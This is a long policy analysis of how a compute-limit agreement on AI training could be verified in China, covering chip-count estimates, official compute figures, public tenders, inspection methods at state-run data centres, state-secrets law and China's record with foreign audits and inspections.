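China is the only country with commercial underwater data centres. The company Highlander runs modules off Hainan and a partly submerged site near Shanghai, which was using 2.3 MW in May 2026. Teague and colleagues studied whether a state could secretly train AI on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, and found that outsiders would have trouble detecting such a cluster once it was running. Its heat would usually be too dispersed to notice, and outsiders might be able to tell from sound that something was there, but not what it was.

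Building and repairing an undersea data centre would be much more conspicuous. Few shipyards can make the pressure vessels, and few ships can lay the power cables. Large training runs also break down often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Many such faults need a person to unplug or clean something. The study concludes that an underground site, or an ordinary-looking industrial building, would be a much easier way to cheat.

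### Counting China's chips

Because buildings are so easy to disguise, Scher and Thiergart recommend also tracking AI chips, and relying more heavily on that. Fewer than 20 factories are needed to make AI chips, so there are far fewer factories to watch than data centres. Outsiders can attempt one form of tracking, chip accounting, without China's help. It involves adding up the chips a country has bought, smuggled and made. If China had many more chips than its declared sites contained, the rest would have to be at undeclared locations.

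*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Zakaria in the newsletter ChinaTalk, is the most detailed public attempt to answer that question. The last row of the table is the sum of the rows above it.

| Origin of the chips | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
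| All chips inside China | about 1.8 million | 1.15 to 3.0 million (the ends of the three ranges added) |

Zakaria is most confident about the legal purchases, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and report their sales. Most of the chips are H20s, which Nvidia weakened to satisfy American export rules. China bought about 1.5 million H20s. Each does about 15% of an H100's arithmetic, so together they equal 224,000 H100s in computing power.

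The smuggling estimate is far weaker. For 2024 it relies on an American think tank's figure of 140,000 chips. For 2025 Zakaria ran a simulation that drew uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and took the median result. This was 240,000 chips until news of a criminal case over an alleged scheme to sell China $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips raised it by 30%, to 312,000.

Epoch AI makes two separate estimates of chip smuggling, one from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and one from evidence of chips on sale inside China, since every smuggled chip must pass through both stages. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts the total at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. That median is nearly 50% higher than Zakaria's, but each median is well within the other estimate's range.

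The table's last row adds up the three low ends and the three high ends, which doesn't give a proper confidence interval because it assumes that all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and a rough calculation gives a range of about 1.4 to 2.7 million H100 equivalents. The three state telecoms report a combined 276.5 EFLOPS, equal to about 280,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The width of the table's range is nearly seven times that amount, and the width of the narrower range is nearly five times. The national estimate is therefore too imprecise to reveal whether the telecoms have twice as many chips as they report.

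Chip accounting therefore cannot reveal a small violation. The 3,700 H100s needed for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP are about 0.2% of Zakaria's total. Even the 370,000 needed for 10²⁷ FLOP are well within the uncertainty about the number of smuggled chips alone. To detect a hidden cluster, a foreign government would need records tracking each chip from the factory onward, and China would have to agree to provide them for the chips it makes.

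Zakaria's full total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents includes about a million that Chinese customers use through data centres abroad, where other governments can ask the owners about them. In a companion article, also part of *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Corvino reached the same total by estimating how much compute China would need to train and run its models. That required a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents, which Corvino scaled up to 2.8 million by assuming that only 20% of all Chinese chips are working at any moment. At 30%, the total would be 1.9 million, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million.

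The agreement between the two articles is weaker support than it looks, because a slightly different guess about idle chips would have removed it. Corvino's approach is also particularly bad at finding secret state projects, because it infers chips from visible uses and, as Corvino notes, military AI leaves almost no public trace.

### Comparing the counts with official totals

Chinese officials put national computing capacity at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. Whether this changes the estimate depends on the numerical precision used for the official figure.

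| Precision assumed | Peak speed of one H100 (trillion operations per second) | H100s needed for 1,590 EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1,979 | about 800,000 |
| 16-bit | 989 | about 1.6 million |
| 32-bit | 67 | about 24 million |

The 32-bit reading is impossible because the whole world has an estimated 20 million H100-equivalents, according to an Epoch AI figure cited by Zakaria. But Chinese planners have used 32-bit figures. Hanso gives the 2025 national goal for all computing as 300 EFLOPS at that precision. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) gives the goal for AI compute as 105 EFLOPS. If that was also a 32-bit figure, switching to 16-bit figures could by itself make China appear to have beaten the goal fifteenfold.

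Of the other two readings, rough satellite estimates favour 16-bit over 8-bit. Inner Mongolia had 277 EFLOPS of AI compute, about 17% of the national total, according to Trivium China (2026). That share suggests the figure dates from the end of 2025. At 8 bits, 277 EFLOPS would equal about 140,000 H100s. Epoch AI's estimates for Ulanqab and Horinger at that date already total 142,000, which would leave nothing for any other data centre in the region. At 16 bits, Inner Mongolia would have the equivalent of about 280,000 H100s, and the two sites would account for about half.

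On that reading, the official total of 1.6 million H100s is close to both Zakaria's 1.8 million and the 1.4 million that remain without the smuggled chips. The comparison can't show whether Chinese data centres report smuggled chips to the government, or whether some owners report nothing. The two totals also count slightly different things, since Zakaria's includes chips that are still in boxes or have burned out.

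Zakaria converts chips to H100 equivalents at 8-bit precision. For most AI chips this makes little difference, because they gain about as much speed from the lower precision as an H100 does. But an analyst who divided China's 16-bit total by the H100's 8-bit speed would get the equivalent of only 800,000 H100s, and comparing that with Zakaria's estimate would wrongly suggest that China had concealed a million chips. Any agreement that relied on declared totals would need to specify the precision or have each side list its chips by model and number.

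### Chips made in China

About half of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents in Zakaria's figure are Chinese-made, so no foreign company has a record of selling them. When Nvidia sells chips to China, the revenue appears in accounts that American regulators can check, but Huawei's sales to China Mobile are between two Chinese companies and stay inside the country. Epoch AI's ownership data has a single category for China, so it can't show how many Huawei chips the state telecoms have.

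Huawei makes more than three-quarters of the domestic total, and estimates of its output agree to within about 5%. Zakaria, using Epoch AI's data, counts about 1.25 million of its Ascend chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives 507,000 for 2024 and 805,000 for 2025, or about 1.31 million. The difference of some 60,000 chips is enough for several large clusters. Neither estimate shows where the chips went, and outsiders are also unsure how well they perform in practice.

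State ownership widens this gap, because Beijing has reportedly ordered new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects Beijing to keep restricting American chips in critical infrastructure to guarantee customers for Huawei and its Chinese rivals. The more closely state companies follow these orders, the fewer of their new chips will appear in Nvidia's accounts. Private companies that still buy or rent Nvidia chips are easier for foreigners to track, at least if they get the chips legally.

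Domestic chips leave some traces abroad, because Chinese factories depend on foreign equipment and have depended on foreign memory. AI chips need stacks of very fast memory, and Epoch AI finds that its supply limits how many chips Huawei can make. An outsider who knew how much memory Huawei had could estimate the maximum number of chips it could produce. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a similar check that compares estimated chip sales with the memory, packaging and silicon wafers those sales would have required.

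This gives a maximum for the whole country, which is useful for judging whether China could equip a huge secret cluster but not for finding a small one. It should also become less useful as China makes more of its own memory, which Epoch AI expects by 2028. For the smaller Chinese chip designers, Zakaria's numbers come largely from company reports. Some of these firms are preparing to sell shares and will have to publish more, but Beijing can influence what these Chinese records contain.

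### Tenders and company reports

Chinese state companies publish much about what they buy. In November 2026 China Telecom invited bids for an estimated 5,248 AI servers, from up to five suppliers, according to Global Times' *Can China's chips power its AI boom?* (2026). At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 42,000 chips. If they performed like Huawei's Ascend 910C, they would add about 32,000 H100-equivalents, a 45% increase on the roughly 72,000 that China Telecom owned in June. The number of chips per server and their speed are both guesses, but outsiders could still learn of a large purchase from the tender before anyone had installed the machines.

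For now, state ownership often makes a company's chips easier to trace. China Telecom bought 4,175 AI servers in its 2023–24 purchasing round for about 8.4 billion yuan, or 2 million yuan each, and China Mobile bought 2,454, according to Yicai Global's *China Mobile Opens World's Biggest Super Computing Hub Run by Global Carrier*. An analyst can use these purchases and the companies' half-yearly results to follow the telecoms' AI compute more closely than ByteDance's, since ByteDance is unlisted and doesn't have to publish accounts.

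The public tender shows what one state company buys openly, but it isn't evidence against smuggling, because a buyer wouldn't be expected to advertise for smuggled chips. Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, cites the tender to argue that China's AI infrastructure is "far from opaque" and that talk of smuggled chips is absurd. Its claim about openness has some merit as far as the telecoms are concerned.

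In July 2025 Bloomberg used official documents to trace plans for 39 data centres, mostly in the western regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai. The companies behind them wanted more than 115,000 Nvidia chips that the United States had barred from sale to China, according to 3DTested's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. About 80,500 of them were for one large cluster. Local officials had approved the projects even though the equipment lists were bound to interest the US government.

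An approval shows what a developer hopes to build, and the documents didn't prove that anybody had obtained the chips. If all 115,000 had arrived, they would have equalled a quarter of Zakaria's smuggling estimate. But Bloomberg learned of the plans from paperwork when satellites might have shown only desert. A foreign government could have used the same documents to decide which sites to photograph.

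Estimates based on satellite images also rely on official information. Epoch AI expects another building at Horinger to start up in late December 2026, partly because a local government announced that the building had passed its completion checks. It also reduces its estimates for Horinger to match the district's reported rack occupancy of about 76%. Without that figure, Epoch AI might have assumed full racks and put the site at about 107,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000.

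### What Beijing could stop publishing

Beijing could most easily withdraw the telecoms' compute totals. Listed companies have to report revenue and spending, but they appear to include the EFLOPS figures only to impress investors. The three companies could drop these figures from their next results, or move new chips to their unlisted parents. Outsiders would then have to guess the number of chips from total spending, which also covers cables and phone masts. The New York Stock Exchange removed all three telecoms in 2021, so no American regulator could object. Beijing would find it harder to control US disclosures by Alibaba and VNET, which are still listed there.

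Tenders would be nearly as easy to stop. China's tendering law exempts projects that involve state secrets, so a telecom could buy the servers for a sensitive cluster without a public tender. It could keep publishing tenders for everything else, and outsiders would see nothing unusual. This is more worrying than a general blackout, because foreign governments would notice if China Telecom stopped publishing tenders altogether.

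Local approvals and announcements would take longer to suppress. Hundreds of county and city governments publish them, and officials like to advertise investment with public ceremonies. Beijing could order these governments to stop, but some would probably forget, or post a notice before the order reached them. A single secret project would be easier to hide, since only one local government would have to keep quiet.

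China's own customs records have helped to expose chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. If Beijing stopped publishing its import figures, analysts would have only the Malaysian figure, which would not suggest smuggling on its own.

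Beijing can't withdraw Nvidia's accounts, other countries' records of memory and equipment exports, or satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* similarly argues that satellites provide a check on permits and company statements. But these sources are strongest on large new buildings and foreign chips, so the Chinese documents matter most where they are weakest, on a few thousand Huawei chips in an old telecom data centre.

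If the telecoms suddenly stopped disclosing their server purchases, that would be a warning sign, but an ambiguous one, since China might hide the purchases to protect a supplier from sanctions, as it may have done with its supercomputers. Negotiators could reduce the ambiguity by writing today's voluntary disclosures into an agreement, so that stopping them would be a breach. They would have to do this while the figures were still public, because if the telecoms stopped publishing them a year before the talks began, other governments would have no recent baseline for checking China's first declaration.

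## What inspectors would need to check inside a state-run centre

Foreign inspectors could count the AI chips in a Chinese state data centre using existing methods. Proving that those chips had not been used for a forbidden training run would be much harder. Inspectors would need either equipment that nobody has finished developing, or access to code and data that Chinese companies and ministries would resist giving. They would face most of these difficulties at a private Chinese data centre too. State ownership would make inspection harder because the state keeps more of the records that inspectors would want to compare, and its centres are more likely to hold government secrets.

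Finding an undeclared site depends on satellite images, chip counts and tips, and is a separate problem from checking a declared one. In Baker and colleagues' framework, a government could cheat at a declared site by lying about a reported job, running an unreported one, or hiding a second cluster elsewhere in the building.

A training limit is easier to check than many other rules on AI, because inspectors need to know how much computing could have gone into training, not what every chip was doing. If a cluster spent three months answering chatbot questions, for example, inspectors wouldn't need to know whose chatbot it was.

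### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues sort verification methods into six "layers", each of which could in principle catch a violation without the others. One uses security features inside the AI chips. Two use equipment attached to the machines: network taps, which copy some of the data passing between chips, and sensors, which measure things like power. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. These could start with little preparation, though their reliability is unclear. The technical layers need much more research, and until that is done a determined state could probably get around them.

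All six are designed for violations that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. A 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 3,700 H100s, which is only just large enough, while a 90-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 370 and is too small.

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of individual methods. "High" means they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means a method needs some invention, which fewer than 200 experts could probably manage in a year. They have low confidence in most of the ratings, which assume governments as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

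| Check | What inspectors collect | What it can prove | Feasibility and time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Chips' identities and locations | The declared chips are where the operator says | High, under 1 year |
| Cameras and seals | Video, and signs of tampering | Nobody has moved or altered the chips | High, 1 to 5 years |
| Network limits | Wiring and settings between groups of chips | The groups can't efficiently train one model together | High, under 1 year |
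| Workload records | Code, data, settings and checkpoints | Nothing alone, but they give inspectors claims to test | High, under 1 year |
| Re-running part of a job | Results of a few repeated segments | The declared job really took place | Medium, 1 to 5 years |
| Interviews | Staff members' accounts | Whether those accounts fit the declaration | High, under 1 year |

### Counting and watching the chips

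Inspectors could check a random sample of the chips on the list instead of all of them. Suppose an operator declared 10,000 chips but had moved 370 of them to a secret site. If inspectors looked for 80 randomly chosen chips, they would have about a 95% chance of discovering that at least one was missing.

This wouldn't reveal chips that the operator had never declared, so inspectors would also have to search the rest of the building. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks the designs of nuclear facilities and visits them during construction to make sure they have no hidden rooms. On a 100 MW telecom campus, where most racks may hold ordinary servers, a full search could take a long time whether the landlord was state-owned or private.

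Inspectors could make some visits by video. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes walkthroughs in which a remote auditor directs someone through the data centre to confirm where the chips are. The paper rates this method as relatively established but relatively invasive. Its methods are for enforcing American export controls, and it suggests that governments could use that experience to prepare for wider AI agreements. A video tour would save inspectors a trip to Qingyang, but they would have to trust that the footage was genuine.

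Cameras and seals keep a count valid between visits. The estimate ranges from one to five years because inspectors could fit some seals to existing chips, while other protections would require new chips.

### Limiting the network

Chips that only run a finished model mostly send and receive text, so they don't need the fast outside links that training needs. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and outside links too slow for training. Inspectors could check the wiring and watch it with cameras without having to see a customer's code.

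One group of 128 H100s at 35% utilisation would need nearly nine months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and about seven years to reach 10²⁵. Limits on the links between groups would have to be strict, though, because developers are getting better at training over slow links. Strict limits could interfere with permitted work, such as running video-generation models.

### Checking the work itself

If chips keep their fast links, inspectors need evidence of what the chips were used for. For a training run, the operator would save everything needed to repeat it, including the data, the settings and regular checkpoints. Inspectors would then choose a few segments at random, rerun each from one checkpoint to the next on a computer that both sides trusted, and compare the results with the saved checkpoints. A match would be good evidence that the declared run took place, although a clever operator might fake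 records that passed the test. Baker and colleagues think ruling this out would take further tests.

Re-running tests the jobs on the list. To look for jobs missing from it, inspectors would add up the time those jobs should have taken and compare this with the time the chips were busy:

chip-hours explained = operations in declared jobs ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the weak point in checking a declared training run, because an operator could under-report it to hide extra training. A declared run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes 6.4 million H100-hours at 35% utilisation but only 5.0 million at 45%. An operator that achieved 45% and reported 35% would have 1.4 million chip-hours to spare, enough for another 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than twice the lowest proposed ceiling, but less than a quarter of 10²⁵ FLOP.

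Inspectors could guard against this by assuming that all operators train efficiently, but then honest operators with poor software would come under suspicion. Baker and colleagues suggest giving those operators technical help. The American government seems very unlikely to agree to make Chinese training more efficient, even to clear honest operators of suspicion.

A supercomputing centre could report a secret training run as a weather simulation, and inspectors couldn't directly apply their methods for re-running AI jobs to check the claim. To address this, the centre could move its simulations to chips that are bad at AI, or inspectors could develop a separate test for each kind of simulation. Inspectors could also ask whether the claimed work made sense for that customer, but a national centre has so many scientific users that almost any work might seem plausible.

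### Talking to staff

Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, excluding Microsoft's staff and probably most of the people who ran the data centres. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit an office controlled by the inspectors. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that an employer couldn't tell who had reported something.

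A government could guard against informants by using a small, loyal team, which could shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering. An employee of a state telecom who spoke to inspectors would be informing on the state that employs them. A ByteDance engineer would take nearly the same risk, because the same police would investigate.

### Where the proposals agree

*How to Catch a GPU*, the survey of eight proposals, counts which methods each one includes.

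| Method | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | 7 of 8 |
| Register of chip locations | 7 of 8 |
| Challenge inspections | 6 of 8 |
| Tamper-proof cameras | 5 of 8 |
| Limits on network speed | 5 of 8 |
| Re-running declared work | 3 of 8 |
| Moving chips into monitored sites | 1 of 8 |

Some of the proposals share authors or draw on one another, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. They also agree most on the simplest methods. Nearly all call for inspectors, but far fewer specify how inspectors would find out what a chip had been computing.

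According to the survey, as developers learned to make dangerous models with less compute, finding hidden sites would become unworkable first, since a small cluster looks like any other commercial building. Checks at known sites should remain workable for longer because inspectors would monitor each chip individually and could, as a last resort, have the power switched off.

That seems right for cameras and power switches, but too optimistic for methods that add up chip-hours. In a telecom cluster of 10,000 Chinese chips, each two-fifths as fast as an H100, the operator would need about 93% of the chips to reach a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Inspectors could therefore rule out a violation by confirming that a tenth of the chip-hours went to something else. If the ceiling were 10²⁴ FLOP, the operator would need only 9% of the chips. Inspectors would then have to account for more than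 90% of the chip-hours, and a margin of error that hardly mattered under the higher ceiling could hide an entire violation.

The survey covers only AI accelerators, not general-purpose processors. Scher and Thiergart likewise use an American export-control definition that excludes most general-purpose processors. LineShine runs entirely on these processors, yet it could pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about six weeks. An agreement with China would therefore have to define the machines it covered by their speed at low precision, whatever the manufacturer called the chip.

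### A telecom centre with many tenants

Suppose China Telecom owned a third of the chips on one of its campuses, a private cloud company another third, and several smaller tenants the rest. China Telecom could let inspectors in, show them the electricity meters and hand over its contracts. It couldn't hand over a tenant's code or training data, so Beijing would have to pass a law requiring every tenant to cooperate, just as it would if the landlord were private.

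Tenants would also have to keep data that they might prefer to delete, such as patients' records or the questions people had asked a chatbot. Baker and colleagues suggest letting tenants store the data themselves, requiring them to keep it for only a few days, or exempting the smallest ones. Storage would add only about 0.01% to the cost of processing the data. Exempting small tenants would be risky because one developer could rent chips through several shell companies, so inspectors would need to check the identities of at least a sample of the exempt customers.

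Network limits would avoid much of this trouble on the parts of the campus that only run finished models. But they would stop the telecom from renting 1,000 connected chips to a customer with a permitted model to train. The telecom could set aside one hall for training, where inspectors would examine the work closely, and limit the links everywhere else. China Telecom and China Unicom both want to sell more tokens from finished models, so they might tolerate this.

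Moving jobs between regions is harder to deal with. A developer could train a model for 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in Horinger, copy the checkpoint to Gui'an for another 4 × 10²⁴, and finish with the same amount in Qingyang. The total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but inspectors visiting any one centre would see a job well below a ceiling of 10²⁵.

To catch a training run split between centres, inspectors would need a rule that any job starting from a partly trained model must come with a record of the earlier training. The first checkpoint in Gui'an should then match the last one in Horinger. A private company with several data centres could also split a run, but inspectors would probably find this more often at the state telecoms, because they are building networks and software to move work around the country.

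### Using and authenticating scheduling records

A central scheduling system such as China Telecom's Xirang could help inspectors follow a job from one site to another. They could use its records to add up a customer's use across the whole country, choose which centres to visit, and check each centre's own logs. The system would help less with the largest training runs, which probably bypass it.

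The inspected state would control these records, so inspectors would need a way to tell whether anyone had falsified them. Digital signatures wouldn't be enough, because a telecom can also sign false records.

A better arrangement would use hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. Every evening, China Telecom could send inspectors a hash of that day's scheduling records without showing them the records. Months later, the inspectors could choose ten days at random and ask for the full files. If anyone had changed a file since its hash was sent, the two would no longer match. Baker and colleagues propose something similar for sampling customers' data. Hashes would prevent China Telecom from altering records undetected after an inspection was announced, but they would not expose records that were false from the start.

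Catching false records would require measurements that the telecom couldn't invent. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record traffic on the link between a cluster and the outside world, so that both sides could verify it later even if neither trusted the other's processors. If Xirang's records described a busy chatbot service but almost no questions had crossed the link, the records would be false.

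One device per cluster would be far easier to install than one per chip, but the per-cluster device exists only as a schematic design. Inspectors would also have to make sure no second cable entered the building. A state telecom lays such cables itself, although a private owner could order one from it.

Inspectors could also use power meters, because a chip that is supposed to be idle shouldn't draw much electricity. One meter on each server would give more precise readings than one for the whole building. Metering every server for the chips China Telecom owns could take about 22,000 meters, assuming eight chips per server, each two-fifths as fast as an H100.

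The chips could also sign a record of their work. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough for this, and warn that a chip's supplier might help the operator cheat if both were from the same country. Foreign inspectors would therefore have particular reason to distrust signed records from new state-funded sites, which reportedly have to use Chinese chips. Records from a private cluster of Nvidia chips would be somewhat easier to trust, since Beijing couldn't order Nvidia to build in a back door, though Beijing could still try to break the chips' security.

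Ownership also affects how many separate parties would have to help falsify the records. At a China Telecom centre, the telecom keeps the scheduling records, site logs and network data, and a state grid company usually keeps the electricity records. If ByteDance ran its own cluster, it would keep the job records, and state companies would keep most of the others. Beijing would then need ByteDance's help to make all the records match. It could probably get that help, but inspectors would have at least one set of records created outside the state.

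### State secrets at centres with defence users

*How to Catch a GPU* leaves out legal and sovereignty problems, which might stop inspectors before any technical problem did. China's legislature adopted a revised Law on Guarding State Secrets in February 2024, and it took effect that May. The English text in Lexis China's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines state secrets as matters that have "a vital bearing on national security and interests", that officials have identified through legal procedures, and that only a limited number of people may know for a set period. The revision kept the original definition, according to WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024).

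That definition applies whoever owns the building. The law's earlier version, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (China Daily, 2010), obliged every enterprise and citizen to guard state secrets. That duty probably survived, since Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* describes most of the 2024 changes as modernisation. A private cloud company that ran simulations for the army would be no freer than a state-owned one to show them to a foreigner.

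The 2024 law treats some organisations differently. It added protection for "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if leaked. The law doesn't define them clearly, according to Winston & Strawn. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* says the rules for handling them will apply mainly to "government agencies and related entities".

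A national supercomputing centre would probably fall into that group, and a state telecom might. A private data centre with only commercial customers probably wouldn't. Managers at a state centre could therefore have a legal reason to withhold ordinary documents, such as a list of the ministries that rent its machines, even if the list contained no state secrets.

Those managers couldn't waive the rules for an inspector. Under regulations in force since September 2024, bodies that can classify information must draw up lists of state secrets, according to China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024). Under the 2010 law, the Central Military Commission decided what counted as a military secret, and it very likely still does.

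Before an agreement took effect, negotiators might be able to use the lists by asking China to confirm that chip counts, power readings and hashes from declared sites were not on any of them. Without that confirmation, an official could classify the figures on the day inspectors asked for them.

### Managed access

Managed access means letting inspectors in far enough to check compliance while protecting secrets unrelated to the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention, to which China belongs, has detailed rules for it. An inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a sample of buildings that they choose. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way.

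A chemical plant can cover equipment and log off computers during an inspection because the inspectors are there to check chemicals. The same measures would block an inspection of an AI data centre, where the inspectors need to check the computers. They would need a way to test the work those computers do without seeing it.

Baker and colleagues describe an inspection arrangement using a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that the inspectors would supply and guard inside a room. Chinese staff would control the area around the room and check everything that left it, including any radio signals. The supercomputing centre would load the records of a job into the cluster, which would re-run part of the job and release only a "yes" or "no" on whether it complied. Elsewhere on the site, Chinese escorts would accompany the inspectors, as escorts do in nuclear arms control, and supervise their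 meter readings. Nobody has yet built a trusted cluster that two rival governments accept.

A centre used by weapons designers might refuse even this, because it would have to bring the records of a secret simulation into a room full of foreign computers. Network limits wouldn't help much either, since large simulations, like AI training, need fast links between thousands of processors.

Inspectors could instead leave part of the machine alone, provided it was too small to break the limit. If defence users had a tenth of LineShine to themselves, they would need more than 14 months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, at the 24% efficiency researchers have measured on the machine. Inspectors would only have to confirm the size of that part and check that it didn't grow. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, however, the same users could break it in about six weeks. Several centres with similar exemptions could also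 break the limit by passing one model between them.

Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites. They also argue that the chips' location matters more than their ownership. A private cluster on a military base could be harder to inspect than a China Telecom cluster in an ordinary business park. But the national supercomputing centres already serve both defence and civilian users, and moving the defence work would mean building or setting aside other machines for it. Inspectors would want to see those machines too, unless they were small.

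### Demanding entry to a suspect site

Six of the eight proposals include challenge inspections, in which one party can demand a visit to a site it suspects. The party needs some evidence to base the demand on, such as a satellite image or a whistleblower's report, so these inspections can't replace the search for hidden sites.

Inspectors could find a violation without catching a training run in progress. The draft treaty that caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP would also require monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 H100s. Three undeclared servers with eight H100s each would therefore be a violation, even if they were switched off when the inspectors arrived.

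An AI agreement would need to let inspectors in much sooner than the Chemical Weapons Convention does, or at least let them watch the exits from the moment an inspection is requested. The convention gives a state up to 108 hours (four and a half days) after inspectors reach the country before it must let them into the site. In that time, a data centre's operators could stop a run, copy the checkpoints elsewhere and wipe the logs. They might also remove the 460 or so servers needed for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, though they would leave behind the power and cooling equipment.

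*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates on-site inspection as something governments could start now. It also cites a judgement that the most demanding kind of audit is not yet feasible. Such an audit would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and constant monitoring for deception.

Before demanding entry, a government could ask for an explanation, then for extra tests, and then for a pause in the suspect cluster's work. A pause would be disruptive at a telecom centre, where hundreds of customers might lose service because of one tenant. A private cloud company would face the same problem, but a pause at a developer's own cluster would mostly affect that developer.

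Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation. That would be reasonable if Beijing kept inspectors out of a ByteDance building with no government customers. But refusing access to a supercomputing centre used by weapons designers would be much weaker evidence of forbidden training, because Beijing would probably refuse even if no such training were happening there.

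## How China has treated foreign inspection of state bodies

China has allowed foreign inspectors to examine state-owned nuclear plants, chemical factories and the audits of companies listed in New York. Beijing set the terms each time, and once it agreed, the organisations under it usually complied. But in 2022, shortly before American inspectors gained access to the audits, five large state companies announced they would leave the US stock market, while Alibaba and many other private companies stayed. State ownership may have made it easier for Beijing to withdraw the companies it least wanted foreigners to examine.

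No foreign inspector is known to have asked to check an AI training run in China. The four kinds of inspection below are the closest comparisons.

| Inspection | Who asks, and under what right | What China has allowed | What it has kept back | How long agreement took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | US audit regulator, under American securities law | Complete audit papers, and interviews | Contact without Chinese officials present | 13 years from China's 2009 restrictions |
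| Exported goods | US Commerce Department, under export rules | Visits to the buyer | Visits without the commerce ministry | Years of delays, then about ten weeks for one group |
| Nuclear plants | International Atomic Energy Agency, under a voluntary agreement | Regular inspections of a few civilian plants | Military sites, and any plant China leaves off its list | About four years from China's offer |
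| Chemical plants | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, under a treaty | Routine inspections of declared plants | Equipment and papers unrelated to the treaty | Over a decade of negotiations among many countries |

### Audit papers

Auditors keep working papers that record how they checked a company's accounts. In 2002 the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of every company listed in the United States, including foreign ones. China resisted, and in 2009 its securities regulator restricted access to audit papers on national security grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a pilot inspection in 2016, but the PCAOB found the access inadequate and the pilot stalled. Chinese authorities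 maintained that they had to review the papers before the Americans could see them, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations*.

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020 required American regulators to ban trading in companies whose auditors the PCAOB couldn't inspect, if the PCAOB found for three years in a row that a foreign government was obstructing it. The PCAOB made its first such finding about China in 2021, so the ban could have begun in 2024. The ban threatened more than 160 companies worth about $1.5 trillion, according to Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight*.

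In April 2022 China published draft rules that dropped a requirement for Chinese authorities to carry out most of any on-site inspection. The two sides signed an agreement on 26 August, 20 months after the American law passed. The Congressional Research Service thought the law had probably prompted the agreement. The threat of a ban may not have been the only reason, because Beijing was also trying to reassure investors after Chinese shares fell steeply that March.

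The agreement let the PCAOB choose which audits to inspect without consulting China, read complete audit papers, and question anyone who had worked on the audits, according to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) from that August. China described a larger role for its own officials, who would obtain the documents, hand them over and take part in the interviews. The inspectors could view some restricted data, such as personal details, but not take copies. Neither government published the text of the agreement, reportedly because China had asked the Americans not to.

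To test the arrangement, more than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. They began with five audits and added three more, one because of something an accounting firm disclosed on the first day of fieldwork. According to the PCAOB's second *FACT SHEET* (2022), Chinese authorities arranged every interview and withheld nothing. The board published the fact sheet on 15 December, when it announced that it had complete access, ending a 13-year dispute within four months of the agreement.

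It is less clear how much of this access involved companies controlled by the central government. According to the December fact sheet, the PCAOB selected the kinds of audit China had previously refused to open, including those of large state-owned enterprises. But in September the Congressional Research Service had written that the first batch contained no state firms managed by the central government. Both could be right, since the PCAOB added audits later and a state-owned enterprise can belong to a province. The fact sheet doesn't name any of the eight companies.

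"Complete" audit papers can also lack secrets that the company never gave its auditor. Davis Polk notes that the draft Chinese rules made listed companies primarily responsible for protecting sensitive information and expected them to help decide whether anything they gave their auditors was a state secret. A company could therefore withhold a contract with the army from its auditor, and the full audit file that inspectors later received would not mention it.

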